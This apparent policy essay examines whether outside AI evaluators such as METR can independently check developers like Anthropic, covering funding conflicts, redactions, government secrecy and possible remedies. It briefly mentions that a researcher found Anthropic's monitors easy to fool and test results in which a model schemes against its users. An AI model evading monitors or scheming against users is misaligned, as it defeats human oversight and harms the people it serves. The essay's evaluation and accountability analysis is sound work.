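Lawrence Chan has complained that evaluators must stay on companies' "good side", and METR's experience with Anthropic only partly answers him. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave it wider access from August. METR made a similar criticism of another part of Anthropic's case in October. This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep working with it. But it can't show which criticisms evaluators have softened or withheld, and it is weak evidence of how a less tolerant developer would react.

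Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they test and don't depend on that company for money or operations.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR meets that standard, pointing out that it has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

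Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is poor because a bank, unlike an AI company, can't tell its supervisor to leave. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. A single METR researcher found that Anthropic's monitors were easy to fool. A small team can find serious problems if it can choose what to examine and publish what it finds, though it can't guarantee that it has found them all.

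Funding raises a similar difficulty. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the same sources fund many evaluators and many of the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents of regulation can then accuse the whole network of lobbying for its own jobs. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for, and Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic.

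Leaving the work to universities would not remove this problem, because much of the charitable funding for AI safety papers also comes from Coefficient Giving. Government funding is more independent of the AI safety movement, though a minister can cut it or change what the institute is asked to look for.

Leicht would separate the two activities more strictly. Governments or civil society groups would commission tests from commercial evaluators with no policy agenda. That would remove one conflict, but only if the customers really were governments or civil society groups. A company that depends on repeat business from AI developers would be under more pressure to please them than METR is.

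### The pull toward dramatic results

A salaried evaluator doesn't need a novel result to impress a hiring committee, but may still want one to attract press coverage. Leicht argues that alarming findings appeal to journalists, founders and people on social media. If a model schemes against its users in a test, "the headline is almost as good with 1% as with 50%", so evaluators gain little from finding out which figure is right. Developers can benefit as well, because a frightening result suggests that their product is powerful.

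An evaluator that favours exciting results when deciding what to publicise has much the same bias as academics who favour positive ones. Registering a plan in advance would help here too, and an evaluator that runs a standard test on every model has less freedom to select for exciting results. SecureBio's public dashboard takes this approach. METR also repeatedly reached an undramatic conclusion in its 2026 reviews, that the risk was low but the evidence for this was poor. But those reviews come from one organisation, and nobody seems to have compared the results evaluators obtain with those they publicise.

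Leicht also noticed that officials may learn to ignore warnings if evaluators keep reporting worrying abilities and companies keep releasing the models. Opponents of regulation can later say that evaluators were worried before and nothing happened. Leicht wants evaluators to end each evaluation with a recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, and to say whether their concern is about this model or a future one.

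Most evaluators avoid giving such advice, partly because it goes beyond what they measured. In Jasanoff's terms, they would be crossing from science into policy. But readers of a system card have to make that policy judgment anyway, usually with less understanding of the test. If evaluators gave a recommendation and explained their reasons, readers could at least argue with it.

### Government secrecy

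Governments can test things that a university shouldn't, but they can also keep far more secret. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

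The government has good reasons to hide an unfixed software flaw or a hazardous biology question, but the case for hiding the framework's rules seems much weaker. If outsiders don't know what the government tests for, or what happens when a model does badly, they can't tell whether it treats companies equally. A developer could also announce that its model had been through government testing without anyone knowing what that meant. The British institute was more open and disclosed a mistake when it reported on its own cyber test.

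### What outsiders lose

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, for practical reasons rather than academic ideals. AI companies rarely share safety methods privately because of legal and social obstacles, so they learn about each other's work mainly through publications. Outside scientists can also contribute if they see the evidence, and they have less to gain from faster development than company employees do.

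Publication also lets readers evaluate the evaluators. If an organisation publishes only a verdict, readers can't distinguish a tough investigation from a friendly one, and a company could hire whoever was easiest to satisfy. Cotra offers METR's report on the July attack on Hugging Face, which included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code, as a reasonable compromise. Cotra writes that a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the people who wrote them.

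The November assessment fell well short of that because of redactions that METR didn't choose. Anthropic wants evaluators because it can't publish everything, so readers will never be able to check everything an evaluator knows. Reviewers inside a closed group can also share a mistaken assumption, as critics of classified weapons research have long complained.

Evaluators that hold other people's secrets also risk having them stolen. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR has 35 people and now has to protect material that could interest spies and rival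 companies, and each additional evaluator gives attackers another target.

### Remedies

A legal right of access would address Chan's objection. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them, including their source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. A company that refuses can face a fine. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. They would let an evaluator criticize a developer without losing its role, but they don't guarantee that the public will see the findings, because the experts must respect confidentiality.

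Audit standards could limit what a developer redacts. SecureBio follows AEF-1, which it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. Under SecureBio's version, a developer can protect business secrets but can't hide a poor result. Anthropic didn't use the veto it held over METR's October review, but such a veto would be hard to reconcile with that rule. A good standard would also have someone other than the developer decide whether each redaction was necessary.

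The evaluators also need checking. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be cheap compared with evaluating a frontier model, and it would replace a lot of speculation about who knows whom.

Rotating academic reviewers could supply some of the criticism that secrecy removes. For the November assessment, three university researchers might have spent a few weeks reading the redacted evidence and published a signed statement on whether it supported METR's conclusions. They would have no continuing relationship with Anthropic to protect. Replacing them regularly would keep them from becoming insiders, and the signed statement would give them something to put on a CV. They would be hard to find, because many of the best-qualified academics have worked for AI companies or hope to, and a strict confidentiality agreement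 might prevent the others from publishing on the same subject later.

Some universities and evaluators already share employees through joint posts. Christopher Summerfield, who co-wrote the critique comparing research on scheming with the ape-language studies, has held a professorship at Oxford and a senior position at the UK AI Security Institute. Someone in a joint post can publish the work that is safe to release and still be paid for the work that isn't. This works best if the university agrees beforehand to count confidential evaluations towards promotion. Otherwise the university will go on rewarding papers, and the time spent on confidential work will look like a gap in the employee's record. Doctoral students are in a weaker position than professors, because a thesis has to contain something that examiners can read.

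Delayed publication suits commercial secrets better than hazardous ones. Anthropic's redactions protect information that might help competitors move faster, and in this field much of that information will be stale within a year or two. Anthropic and METR could agree in advance when each redaction will expire, and Anthropic would have to justify any extension. The evidence would come too late to affect decisions about the original model, but readers could check whether METR's judgement had been sound before trusting its judgement of the next model.
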